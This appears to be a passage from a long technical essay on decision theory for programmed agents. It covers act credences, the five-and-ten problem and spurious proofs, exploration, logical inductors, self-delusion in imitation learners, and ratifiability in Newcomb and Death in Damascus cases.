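An agent's probabilities for its own actions, or act credences, have other uses. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save effort by giving little thought to unattractive options it is unlikely to choose, much as a chess program might search the most likely moves first. Hájek adds examples from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, where players act on signals, the standard account assumes that everybody knows every player's probabilities of acting, including their own. Trembling-hand equilibrium, another solution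 concept, gives each player a tiny probability of making a slip. In the theories of Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, deliberation consists largely of revising act credences.

Spohn told Rabinowicz that uses of this kind treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, and he thinks that is a mistake. He may be right about the philosophy, but a programmer implementing an agent still has to build its deliberation process.

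### Is it irrational to have them?

Hájek's objections mostly concern rationality. A diner choosing between red and white wine is uncertain what she will order, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Suppose she gives red wine a probability of 0.5 before she starts to deliberate. On the strong thesis, that credence disappears when she begins deliberating, and a new one appears once she has decided. The first change, at least, breaks the Bayesian rule for revising credences, because it isn't a response to any evidence about the wine. She also seems able to judge, while deliberating, that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol.

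Another of his cases could easily arise for software. An agent knows the situations of two agents and that it is one of them, but not which one. If it may not predict itself, it can't safely predict either of them. Similarly, a program reading the records of two running processes, one of them its own, would have to stop forecasting both if it couldn't tell which was its own.

Hájek also answers Levi's worry that a self-predicting agent has nothing left to choose. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally. Even an agent that is certain of this may need time to work out which option is best, and until then it can't rule out the others. An ideal agent that saw the answer at once wouldn't deliberate. Hájek's answer applies to most programs, because they take time to compute their choices, but a program that can prove its own output in advance raises a further difficulty.

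Joyce's second reply to Levi is that act credences are necessary for understanding agency. To regard an act as under its control, an agent must be certain that deciding on the act would bring it about. Joyce thinks of the decision as a belief that makes itself true. As A comes to look better than the alternatives, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on A, and it has decided once it is certain. Because the belief makes itself true, the agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it was likely to do, which Joyce calls evidential autonomy.

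Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. He also uses Levi's word when he calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", though he thinks they are tied to things that do explain action. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terms, since what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision Levi would call an intention. This is persuasive about Joyce and Levi, but a programmer still has to decide whether the act probability, whatever it is called, affects the probability that the box is full.

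In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend part of the crowding-out thesis. They first argue that gaps in credence are ordinary. For example, a detective weighing new evidence has given up her old credence but hasn't yet formed a new one. They then imagine two machines that choose at random. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. Total Dice Head unplugs its own processor and tosses that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. Whether such a machine can predict itself while choosing depends only on how it was built.

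Liu and Price think people also have a deeper kind of gap, which they explain with the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. If you ask yourself whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather and not about your mind. Similarly, a hotel guest asked whether he will have toast thinks about whether to have it. If he instead cites how often he has had it before, he still hasn't ordered. On this view, deciding what to do displaces the evidence-based forecast of what one will do. Liu and Price restrict the claim to the agent, meaning whatever takes responsibility for the choice. They concede that the guest and a phone that predicts his breakfasts, taken together, do have such a forecast.

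In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek refutes many bad arguments but misses the strongest version of the thesis, which she takes from Berislav Marušić. Her example is someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is considering a marathon. She compares this with a marathon that admits runners by a lottery with a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But only sticking to the training is up to the runner, so Vavova thinks the runner would be mistaken to treat the two figures alike.

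On Vavova's view, an agent can rationally have credences about her own acts, but they have a different relevance while she is deliberating. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should use that knowledge to plan for support, not as a reason to regard the outcome as beyond her control. Vavova leaves the formal details open but suggests, among other things, that a runner's credence that she will fail could be lower than the statistics indicate. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using self-prediction but argues for limiting its role.

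Vavova's examples, however, depend on months of later choices, which Levi and Joyce both allow an agent to predict. A program that finishes a type of long task 30% of the time should probably use that figure when deciding whether to start one. If it used a higher figure because finishing was "up to it", it would start too many tasks.

### Three designs

For a programmer, the dispute is about whether the world model should have a variable for the program's own act and, if so, which other parts of the program may use the act's probability.

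| Design | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| No act variable | Takes both boxes, but can't value the game | No recommendation |
| Act credence kept out of the valuation | Takes both boxes and can predict this, but values the game with an unrelated p | Recommendation depends on an unrelated probability for Death's location |
| Act credence feeds the valuation | Takes both boxes and values the game at about $11,000 | Recommendation depends on the act credence |

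The simplest design leaves the act out of the model and treats it as an input, as AIXI does. This works if the act is correlated only with its own effects, and Spohn is right that the agent then has no use for a probability of its own act. When there is a predictor, the agent can still compare the two acts for a full box and for an empty one, and so take both boxes. But it can't combine a probability that the box is full with the predictor's known accuracy, because together they imply a probability for the act.

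If a programmer sets the agent's probability for its own act to p = 0.5, whether or not that is accurate, the program will pay up to $501,000 to play a game that earns it an average of $11,000, because it always takes both boxes and the predictor nearly always foresees this. Keeping the act out of an embedded agent's model is also hard, since a model that predicts the voltage on the program's output wire implicitly assigns a probability to the act.

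The second design stores act credences but keeps them out of the valuation. Rabinowicz describes a mind with separate modules for beliefs and choices, and a screen between them. Hájek reports Huw Price's suggestion that act credences are "muted" during deliberation, so that they don't guide the decision. Levi's 2007 position also permits this design. Such a program can report what it will probably do, which is useful to its operators.

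But the screen between the belief module and the choice module also has to block everything correlated with the act. Suppose the belief module assigns probability 0.01 to the box being full, while the choice module uses 0.5. The program then puts two prices, 1 cent and 50 cents, on a ticket that pays $1 if the box is full. If the programmer fixes this by passing the 0.01 to the choice module, the agent's probability for its own act indirectly affects the valuation.

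The third design deliberately lets the act credence help determine P(K). The program never treats an act's probability as a reason to choose it, so it avoids the reasoning that Joyce and Levi both reject. A causal agent that may meet predictors needs this design, because the other two leave it with either no credence about the forecast or one that ignores what it knows about itself.

The drawback is that the program needs a procedure for revising its act credences as it chooses. There may also be no correct definite forecast for it to find. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that full information about a free agent may not be enough to predict it, even if the agent doesn't randomise. A program that reads a forecast of its own output and does the opposite will make any definite forecast it reads false, though it can still store a probability between 0 and 1.

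### Human freedom and a stored number

The thesis appeals partly because of ideas about free will. The philosopher Jennie Louise discusses an argument that deliberation presupposes agency, while predicting oneself presupposes that one is merely an object moved by outside causes. Hájek replies that onlookers can predict a person's choice without denying that she is an agent, and that she can do the same for herself. This reply is even easier to accept for a program. Its choice procedure is already a causal process, and storing 0.7 for "my output will be A" doesn't stop the procedure or determine its result unless someone has connected the number to the procedure.

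Whether Joyce's evidential autonomy carries over to a program depends on how the program's credences about its actions are connected to what it does. Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot's credence that it will run exceeds 0.5. A high credence then makes itself true, and the robot loses no accuracy by ignoring its past behaviour. In most designs, the credence would be a forecast that a separate procedure can overrule, and ignoring past behaviour would make the forecast worse. Suppose a program has taken both boxes in 990 of its last 1,000 games and now sets q, its credence that it will take only one box, to 1 because it considers itself free. It will value two-boxing at $991,000, although the predictor has almost certainly left the opaque box empty again.

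*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) relies on this autonomy to argue that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to EDT. Joyce says that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so close to the causes of those acts that the agent can create evidence outweighing any earlier correlation. Whether this is true of a program depends on how the program is built.

For a program, transparency mainly means that the planner's choice takes precedence over any forecast of it. If a forecasting module gives A a probability of 0.8 but the planner, which controls the output, selects B, the program will do B and the forecast has to change. Liu and Price make a similar point about tennis, where a phone that predicts the line-calling system's ruling has no authority over the call. Their deeper claim is about agents that take responsibility for their choices. A designer can store and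 use a program's probabilities for its own actions without deciding whether the program takes responsibility in this sense.

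## Estimating the results of actions the agent knows it will not take

A program that evaluates its options using the probabilities it assigns to its own actions will often be nearly certain what it will do. It still needs values for the actions it expects to reject, because it rejects them by comparing the values of all its options.

An agent can't always use conditional probability to estimate the results of an act it knows it will not take, because the calculation divides by the probability of the act. If that probability is zero, the result is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an ideal Bayesian agent can't avoid this problem. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the output of a deterministic program follows logically from its source code and input. An ideal agent that knows its own code and input is therefore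 certain which act it will take before it compares its options.

A tiny probability makes the fraction defined, but not necessarily useful. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that is almost certain to take a worse act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and takes the $10 only if a ray has damaged it. The damage has a probability of one in a million and costs $100. Then:

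Evidential value of taking $10 = $10 − $100 = −$90

Causal value of taking $10 = $10 − 0.000001 × $100 = $9.9999

An evidential agent values taking the $5 at $5, and will take it. Its belief that it would be damaged whenever it took the $10 is accurate, so more thought won't correct it. The causal agent uses the formula for do(a) given earlier. Here the hidden state s is whether the agent is damaged, and the probability of damage stays at one in a million whichever act the agent considers.

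The last term in that formula, P(e given s and a), is defined for every combination of state and act, so it covers taking $10 even if the agent never does. For the same reason, a causal agent that is certain it will two-box in Newcomb's problem can still value one-boxing at $10,000.

If a program stores only the joint probabilities of states, acts and outcomes, it can't calculate the probability of an outcome e given a state s and an act a that it knows it will not take, because it would have to divide by P(s and a), which is zero. A causal graph with its rules therefore contains information that the program's probabilities lack. Either the programmer has to write this information in by hand, or the program has to deduce it from a description of the world or learn it from experience.

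### The five-and-ten problem

Deduction ought to work if the program has a complete and correct description of its situation. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how it can fail. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In their version, the world is a program U that pays whatever the agent A takes, and both programs have access to each other's source code:

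```
U():  return A()

A():  search for proofs of statements of the form
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
      if some proof has x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The numbers x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof for a long but limited time, and takes the $10 unless it finds one showing that the $5 is better. Since U pays $10 for taking the $10, one would expect the agent to find no such proof.

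In logic, however, "X implies Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" are both true. Let P be the statement that taking $5 pays 5 and taking $10 pays 0, where both halves are implications of this kind. By Löb's theorem (1955), a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. The same holds for any other statement, so a consistent system can prove such a sentence only for statements that it can also prove outright.

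The argument that the agent takes the $5 then has six steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. The proof has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The agent does not return 10, which makes the second half true.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The proof system can establish this for itself, because it has the code of both programs.
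5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would be worth nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. A person who knows she will take the $10 may also have absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but they do no harm because she is making the right choice anyway. The agent's absurd belief does harm because it leads the agent to keep choosing the $5.

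The example is slightly contrived, because the agent treats $10 as a default and looks only for reasons to take $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

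*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives an example of this for an agent modelled on updateless decision theory, a rival to CDT and EDT. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. The program looks for a proof that act 1 pays 5 and that everything else pays at most 5, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and takes act 1, although the alternative pays 10.

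This can also happen by accident. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof has to follow that computation, but a spurious proof can skip it because that part of U never runs, so a program that favours short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right act. A correct choice in a test is therefore weak evidence that a program has estimated its alternatives properly.

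### What a supplied causal graph removes

The spurious proof works only if the agent's code still determines the act while the agent evaluates the alternatives. In step 3, the second half of P is true only because the code returns 5. The intervention do(10) deletes the rule for the act, so that premise is no longer available. The rule for the payoff remains, and it gives 10 for taking $10 and 5 for taking $5. A program that receives this graph takes the $10 even if it is certain that it won't.

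A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a similar fix, in which the proof searcher's axioms don't include the agent's source code. The commenter says this restores a clean separation between the decision process and everything else. do(a) also requires this separation, but only at the act and only during the evaluation. The rest of the model can still contain the agent's hardware, code and act credences.

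Supplying a causal graph solves the five-and-ten problem for someone who is building a causal agent and can draw the graph. Demski and Garrabrant would say that this leaves the difficult part to the programmer. The problem looks easy from outside because we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can insert different agents in its place, and they consider making this separation most of the work. The agent can't observe how the world depends on its act. Demski and Garrabrant are right that a supplied graph doesn't explain how an agent could make the separation for itself.

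The same commenter prefers a solution that doesn't use causation, in which the agent takes the act with the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning the largest u for which it can prove "if I take this act, I get at least u". The agent can easily prove that taking $10 pays at least 10, so the guarantee for whichever act it chooses is at least 10. Since it does take that act, it actually gets at least 10, and only the $10 bill pays that much. A spurious proof that the $10 pays nothing has no effect, because a low guarantee never replaces a higher one.

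This agent doesn't follow causal decision theory (CDT). If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code, the agent can prove that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000, while the non-spurious proof for two-boxing guarantees only $1,000, so it takes one box. An agent can therefore solve the five-and-ten problem without following CDT.

### Learning by trying

People often suggest that real agents are never quite certain of their acts, because hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. The cosmic-ray case also shows that what happens after a hardware failure is poor evidence of what the alternatives would normally lead to. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* agrees that uncertainty helps little. It attributes the problem to inferring the value of an act from the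 circumstances in which one would have chosen it, which a causal decision theorist would agree is a mistake.

A better remedy is to make the agent take every act some of the time. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the act that looks best. If it faces similar choices often enough, it collects real data about every act. A rule can implement this by making the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices.

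Exploration makes the agent sometimes take the worse act. With two acts and ε = 0.01, this happens about 50 times in 10,000 decisions. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent loses $250 out of a possible $100,000. If the worse act wrecks the machine, the agent should not take it even once.

Exploration can also give the wrong answer, because an act may have different results when the agent takes it unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would never steal. If the agent steals only during rare random exploration, the theft may go unforeseen or unpunished, so the agent's records show that stealing is profitable, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

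The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which act will come up. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a small version with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, then:

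P(full box) = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Suppose α is 0.9, and a simple learner records its average reward from each act and gradually shifts towards the better one. If it currently one-boxes 90% of the time, the box is full in 82% of rounds, whichever act it takes. It averages $8.20 from taking one box and $9.20 from taking two, so it shifts towards two. By the time it nearly always takes both, the averages have fallen to about $1 for one box and $2 for two, whereas always one-boxing would have earned an average of $9.

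This learner has no causal rule, but it ends up taking both boxes as a causal agent would. The randomness that selects its act is independent of what is in the box, so its records amount to a randomised experiment. Aryal and colleagues cite a general result by Bell and others (2021) that agents that learn the values of acts in such environments can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies that still look best once the agent is following them. Such agents may never reach the policy that earns the most.

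Aryal and colleagues built an agent that one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. Always one-boxing instead of always two-boxing raises the probability of getting the $10 by 2α − 1 and costs $1, so it has the higher expected payoff when 10 × (2α − 1) exceeds 1. They gave the agent the payoffs and α in advance, so, as they note, it has nothing to learn in this test. The agent also compares whole policies instead of acts. The result shows the effect of ranking policies, but is not evidence of what an agent would discover by trial and error.

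### Agents built on logical inductors

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs longer. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on claims and gain or lose money as proofs come in. It can assign probabilities to the output of a program that hasn't finished running, even if that program is an agent that uses the inductor to choose its action.

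Without exploration, such an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem in much the same way as the proof searcher. Suppose taking $5 is worth 0.5 and taking $10 is worth 1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The market then cancels the bets about the $10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets next time. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever.

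Two designs add exploration using a self-referential sentence S: "the inductor gives S a probability below ε". The agent explores whenever S is true. The inductor's probability for S settles near ε, because a probability that stayed well below ε would be too low for a true sentence, and one that stayed well above ε would be too high for a false one. The agent therefore can't predict its explorations much better than by giving each a probability of about ε. When it explores, it takes the act it least expects to take, so in the long run it takes each of its m acts in at least a fraction ε/m of its decisions.

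The designs differ in which rounds they use to value an act. The evidential version, LIEDT, uses every round in which the agent takes the act, while the causal version, LICDT, uses only those in which it takes the act by exploring:

LIEDT value of act a = E(U given that the agent takes a)

LICDT value of act a = E(U given that the agent takes a and S is true)

LICDT is based on the idea that a randomly chosen act should be correlated only with its effects, not with anything causally upstream of it.

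The two versions agree more often than their names suggest. If an agent has settled on one act and takes the others only when it explores, all its data about the others come from exploration, so the two formulas give the same value for each of them. They can give different values for the usual act only if the environment responds differently to exploratory and ordinary choices. If each act has a fixed payoff and no two payoffs are equal, both versions provably converge on the same behaviour. In a wider class of problems, where the payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities of the acts and don't depend on whether the agent is exploring, the two versions have the same possible resting points, but there is no proof that they will reach the same one.

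Both can also depart from the theories they are named after. Suppose the predictor in a Newcomb problem consults the agent's own inductor and fills the opaque box with probability f, the inductor's forecast probability that the agent will one-box. The full box is worth 10, and one-boxing reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Since the agent can look up f, it values one-boxing at 10f − 1 and two-boxing at 10f. Its act gives no further evidence about the box once it knows f, so LIEDT takes two boxes even though it is supposed to be evidential.

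If the predictor instead foresees every act, including the exploratory ones, one-boxing always yields 9 and two-boxing always yields 0, so both agents learn to take one box. LICDT's choice is a mistake by CDT's standards, because the act still has no influence on a box that was filled earlier. LICDT's exploration was not a properly randomised experiment, since the predictor knew in advance how each random choice would turn out.

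LICDT makes the same mistake when someone blackmails it. Suppose a disaster that would cost the agent 2 has a probability of 0.01. An honest researcher can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response. If either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay, but not both, the researcher sends a letter asking for a payment of 1. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a version of this problem against EDT, and says that CDT refuses to pay because paying doesn't affect the disaster. But when LICDT gets the letter and explores, it finds that a disaster always happens when it refuses and never when it pays. It values paying at −1 and refusing at −2, so it pays.

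Under some exploration rules, the agent refuses for a worse reason. If disasters are much rarer than explorations, receiving a letter usually means that the agent is about to pay. If the agent's rule is to choose a different action when it is too confident about what it will do, it will then refuse because it was too confident that it would pay.

Exploration gives causal values only if its source of randomness is independent of everything the act doesn't influence. A physical random number generator would meet this condition if no predictor could foresee its output. A pseudorandom sequence may fail to meet it if a predictor with more computing power can work out the sequence in advance.

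An agent can also estimate the value of an act it never takes by starting from beliefs that give every act a positive probability and letting the small probabilities shrink towards zero. In the five-and-ten problem, the conditional value of taking the $10 is $10 at every step, so an evidential agent that uses the limit takes the $10. But accidental correlations can remain in the limit. Suppose the agent chooses in two stages. The first stage either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which takes 0.5 or 1. If the beliefs in the sequence correlate "the second stage takes 1" with "the first stage takes 0", the second stage will take 0.5. A causal rule would ignore this correlation, because the second choice has no influence on the first.

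### Learning from records that include the agent's own acts

Many programs learn about actions from records of what others did. A model trained on these records predicts both actions and observations, so one can turn it into an agent by having it perform the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such an agent can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence.

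The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The program learns a model from records of the expert, which don't show how the expert knew. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will always find the prize.

Now the program has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It samples an act from its model and opens, say, box 1. If it updates on this act as it would on one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. If it treats the act as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5:

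P(prize given a) = 1

P(prize given do(a)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

When the program can see where the prize is, the two calculations agree. They also agree if the causal arrow is reversed, so that opening a box determines where the prize is, because P(prize given do(a)) is then also 1. As in the smoking example, the records fit either graph, so the program can't use them to determine which calculation is right.

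The delusion can outlast contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also model a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in this case picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Write θ for the best arm, a for the arm pulled and o for the result. The two ways of updating are:

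Act as evidence: P(θ given a and o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ and a)

Act as intervention: P(θ given do(a) and o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o given θ and a)

Suppose the program pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is a bad arm as it is if arm 3 is the best arm, so it should count against arm 3. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm. If the program updates on its own pull as if an expert had made it, then each time it pulls arm 3 and loses, it doubles its odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than any particular other arm.

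| Losing pulls of arm 3 in a row | Credence that arm 3 is best, own acts as evidence | Credence that arm 3 is best, own acts as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. The program settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it treated its own acts as evidence, but when it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run. Six runs are not many, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

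The same mistake can affect a language model, whose context mixes its own words with its user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence, even after the customer corrects it. The effect is small when the model can observe most of what the expert knew. Otherwise, training the model on text it generated reinforces its errors.

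One proposal is to train the program to treat its own acts as interventions. The program predicts the expert's act and then takes an act of its own. The expert says what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the program more if it had given that answer a lower probability. The expert must be present during training. With recordings alone, the method fails as soon as the program does something the recorded expert did not, because the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the program's act doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different in that recording.

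An agent that meets predictors should not treat every past act as an intervention, because in Newcomb's problem having taken both boxes is real evidence that the million is not there. In the prize example, the mistake was to apply the expert's rule to the program. The program chose without any information about the prize, so a correct model gives its act the same probability wherever the prize is, and updating on the act does not change the agent's beliefs about the prize's location. An agent can therefore learn from its past acts if its model distinguishes them from other people's and has the right rule for each. A causal agent still needs do(a) for the act it is evaluating, and it should hold that act's unobserved causes fixed.

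### An embedded agent that updates on its acts

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct an agent that learns about itself and its surroundings together. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its credences in these universes on both kinds of evidence.

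To choose an act, this agent has to estimate how its observations would depend on that act. Meulemans and colleagues describe an evidential and a causal way to do this. The evidential agent adds the candidate act to its history, updates its credences in the universes, and predicts what it will observe. It then follows the embedded best response, their name for the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. The causal agent would use the intervention do(a), so the candidate act would not change its credences in the universes.

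The difference matters when the agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives equal credence to a universe where both players cooperate and one where both defect. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, because the act reveals which universe the agent is in. With do(a), the copy has a 0.5 probability of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

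Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential version. It allows forms of cooperation that a causal agent can't achieve, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The first reason will appeal to a designer who wants copies to cooperate, but a causal decision theorist doesn't have to accept it as an objection. The second is a matter of convenience, and Ortega and colleagues had already shown that using such conditional probabilities without a correct model of the agent's own actions can produce delusions.

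The evidential version also requires every act to have a positive probability after every history, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random guarantees this, so every conditional probability is defined, but the cosmic-ray problem remains. Suppose the agent gives 0.99 credence to a universe in which it always takes the $5 and receives $5. The remaining 0.01 goes to a random universe that pays $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability, for an average of $4. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the agent values the $10 bill at $4 and the $5 bill at just under $5. It takes the $5 and never gets the observation that would correct its estimate for the $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the agent's predictions converge to the truth, but only for the acts it takes.

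With do(a), the credences stay at 0.99 and 0.01, and taking the $10 is worth 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $4 = $9.94. This calculation requires a payoff for taking the $10 in the first universe, which gives that act probability zero. A universe that is only a probability distribution over histories has no such payoff. A programmer who wants the causal version must therefore store each universe in two parts, one that predicts the agent's acts and one that gives the results of every act, including those the first part excludes.

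## Reaching a choice when the prediction and the choice depend on each other

Even if a program has stored the results of every act, it needs credences about which act it will choose before it can compute the acts' causal values. These credences change the values in both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, but they change the choice only in Death in Damascus.

In that problem, Death waits in whichever city it expects the agent to choose. Suppose now that the agent starts in Damascus, so that going to Aleppo costs 10. Let survival be worth 100 and dying 0, and let Death forecast each act with 90% accuracy. If the agent's act credence in going to Aleppo is q, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The causal values are therefore:

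CDT value of Aleppo = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8q) − 10 = 80 − 80q

CDT value of Damascus = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 10 + 80q

| Act credence in Aleppo (q) | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.4375 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 |

The other city looks better as the agent becomes more confident that it will go to a particular city. The two cities have equal value only at q = 0.4375.

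### Evaluating once

The simplest procedure uses whatever act credences the program starts with:

```
evaluate_once(q):
    compute the CDT value of each act, using q
    return the act with the highest value
```

This procedure always terminates. It sends the agent to Damascus if q starts at 0.5 and to Aleppo if q starts at 0.4. But the choice gives the agent reason to revise q. An agent that starts at 0.5 and knows its own procedure can work out that it will stay in Damascus, so its q should be 0, which makes Aleppo better by 70.

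Andy Egan (2007) used cases of this kind as counterexamples to CDT, and Joyce puts numbers on one of them. An agent has a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. In the agent's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder: 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. A single evaluation gives shooting a value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent shoots. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so once the agent is sure it will shoot, it values shooting at −5. Egan concludes that CDT recommends shooting when the only rational choice is to refrain.

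Joyce rejects both halves of that conclusion. In his view, CDT requires an agent to evaluate acts with its current credences, but not to act on its first evaluation. The agent should wait until its credences include all the available evidence about what its acts would cause and allow it to be confident that it will do what looks best. The first evaluation meets neither condition. The agent ranks shooting above refraining but gives shooting a probability of only 28%, and its credences don't yet include the evidence from this ranking that it will shoot and therefore has the lesion.

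This reply is a good one when the agent is a program, because the program has the ranking in memory as soon as it computes it, and there is no good reason for it to ignore the ranking. The programmer then needs a procedure that takes the ranking into account.

### Requiring a ratifiable act

One option is to accept only a ratifiable act, meaning one that still has the best expected effects once the agent is sure it will perform it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT's recommendations into line with CDT's, which it does only in some cases. A program can check each act in turn:

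```
ratifiable_acts():
    for each act a:
        compute all CDT values, using certainty that the act is a
        if no act has a higher value than a, keep a
    return the acts kept
```

This procedure also terminates, but it may return an empty list. An agent sure of going to Aleppo values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 90. An agent sure of staying in Damascus values Damascus at 10 and Aleppo at 80, so neither act is ratifiable. Egan's case has the same structure, because an agent sure that it will refrain thinks it probably has steady hands and so values shooting at 7.5.

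The list of acts that pass the test may also be too long. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players who follow the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. An agent that is sure it will choose either act prefers that act, so both acts pass the test, even though each player gets twice as much when both choose a.

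Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, accepted that CDT makes no recommendation when no act is ratifiable, because he considered such cases pathological. A program can't avoid choosing this way, since returning nothing also has effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule for two options, from J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, that always gives an answer. To measure how far each act falls short of being ratifiable, the rule supposes that the agent is sure of performing it and subtracts the other act's value from its own. Aleppo scores 0 − 90 = −90 and Damascus scores 10 − 80 = −70, so the agent stays in Damascus. In Joyce's version of the murder case, shooting scores −5 and refraining scores −7.5, so the rule recommends shooting, which anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find hard to accept.

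### Revising the credences until they settle

The program can move its act credences toward whichever act currently looks better, instead of testing certainties, but it must move them only part of the way. If it starts at q = 0.5 and moves them all the way, q drops to 0, which favours Aleppo, then jumps to 1, which favours Damascus, and the loop never ends.

Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation changes the credences more gradually. Joyce gives one version of the rule, which requires positive values:

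new credence in a = old credence in a × (CDT value of a) / (average CDT value)

The average weights each act's value by its current credence. Acts that are better than average gain credence and the others lose it.

```
deliberate(q):
    repeat:
        compute the CDT values, using q
        revise the act credences by the rule above
    until they change by less than some tolerance
    return the act credences
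```

For Death in Damascus, the rule simplifies to new q = 8q / (1 + 16q). An agent that starts out 90% sure of going to Aleppo settles quickly:

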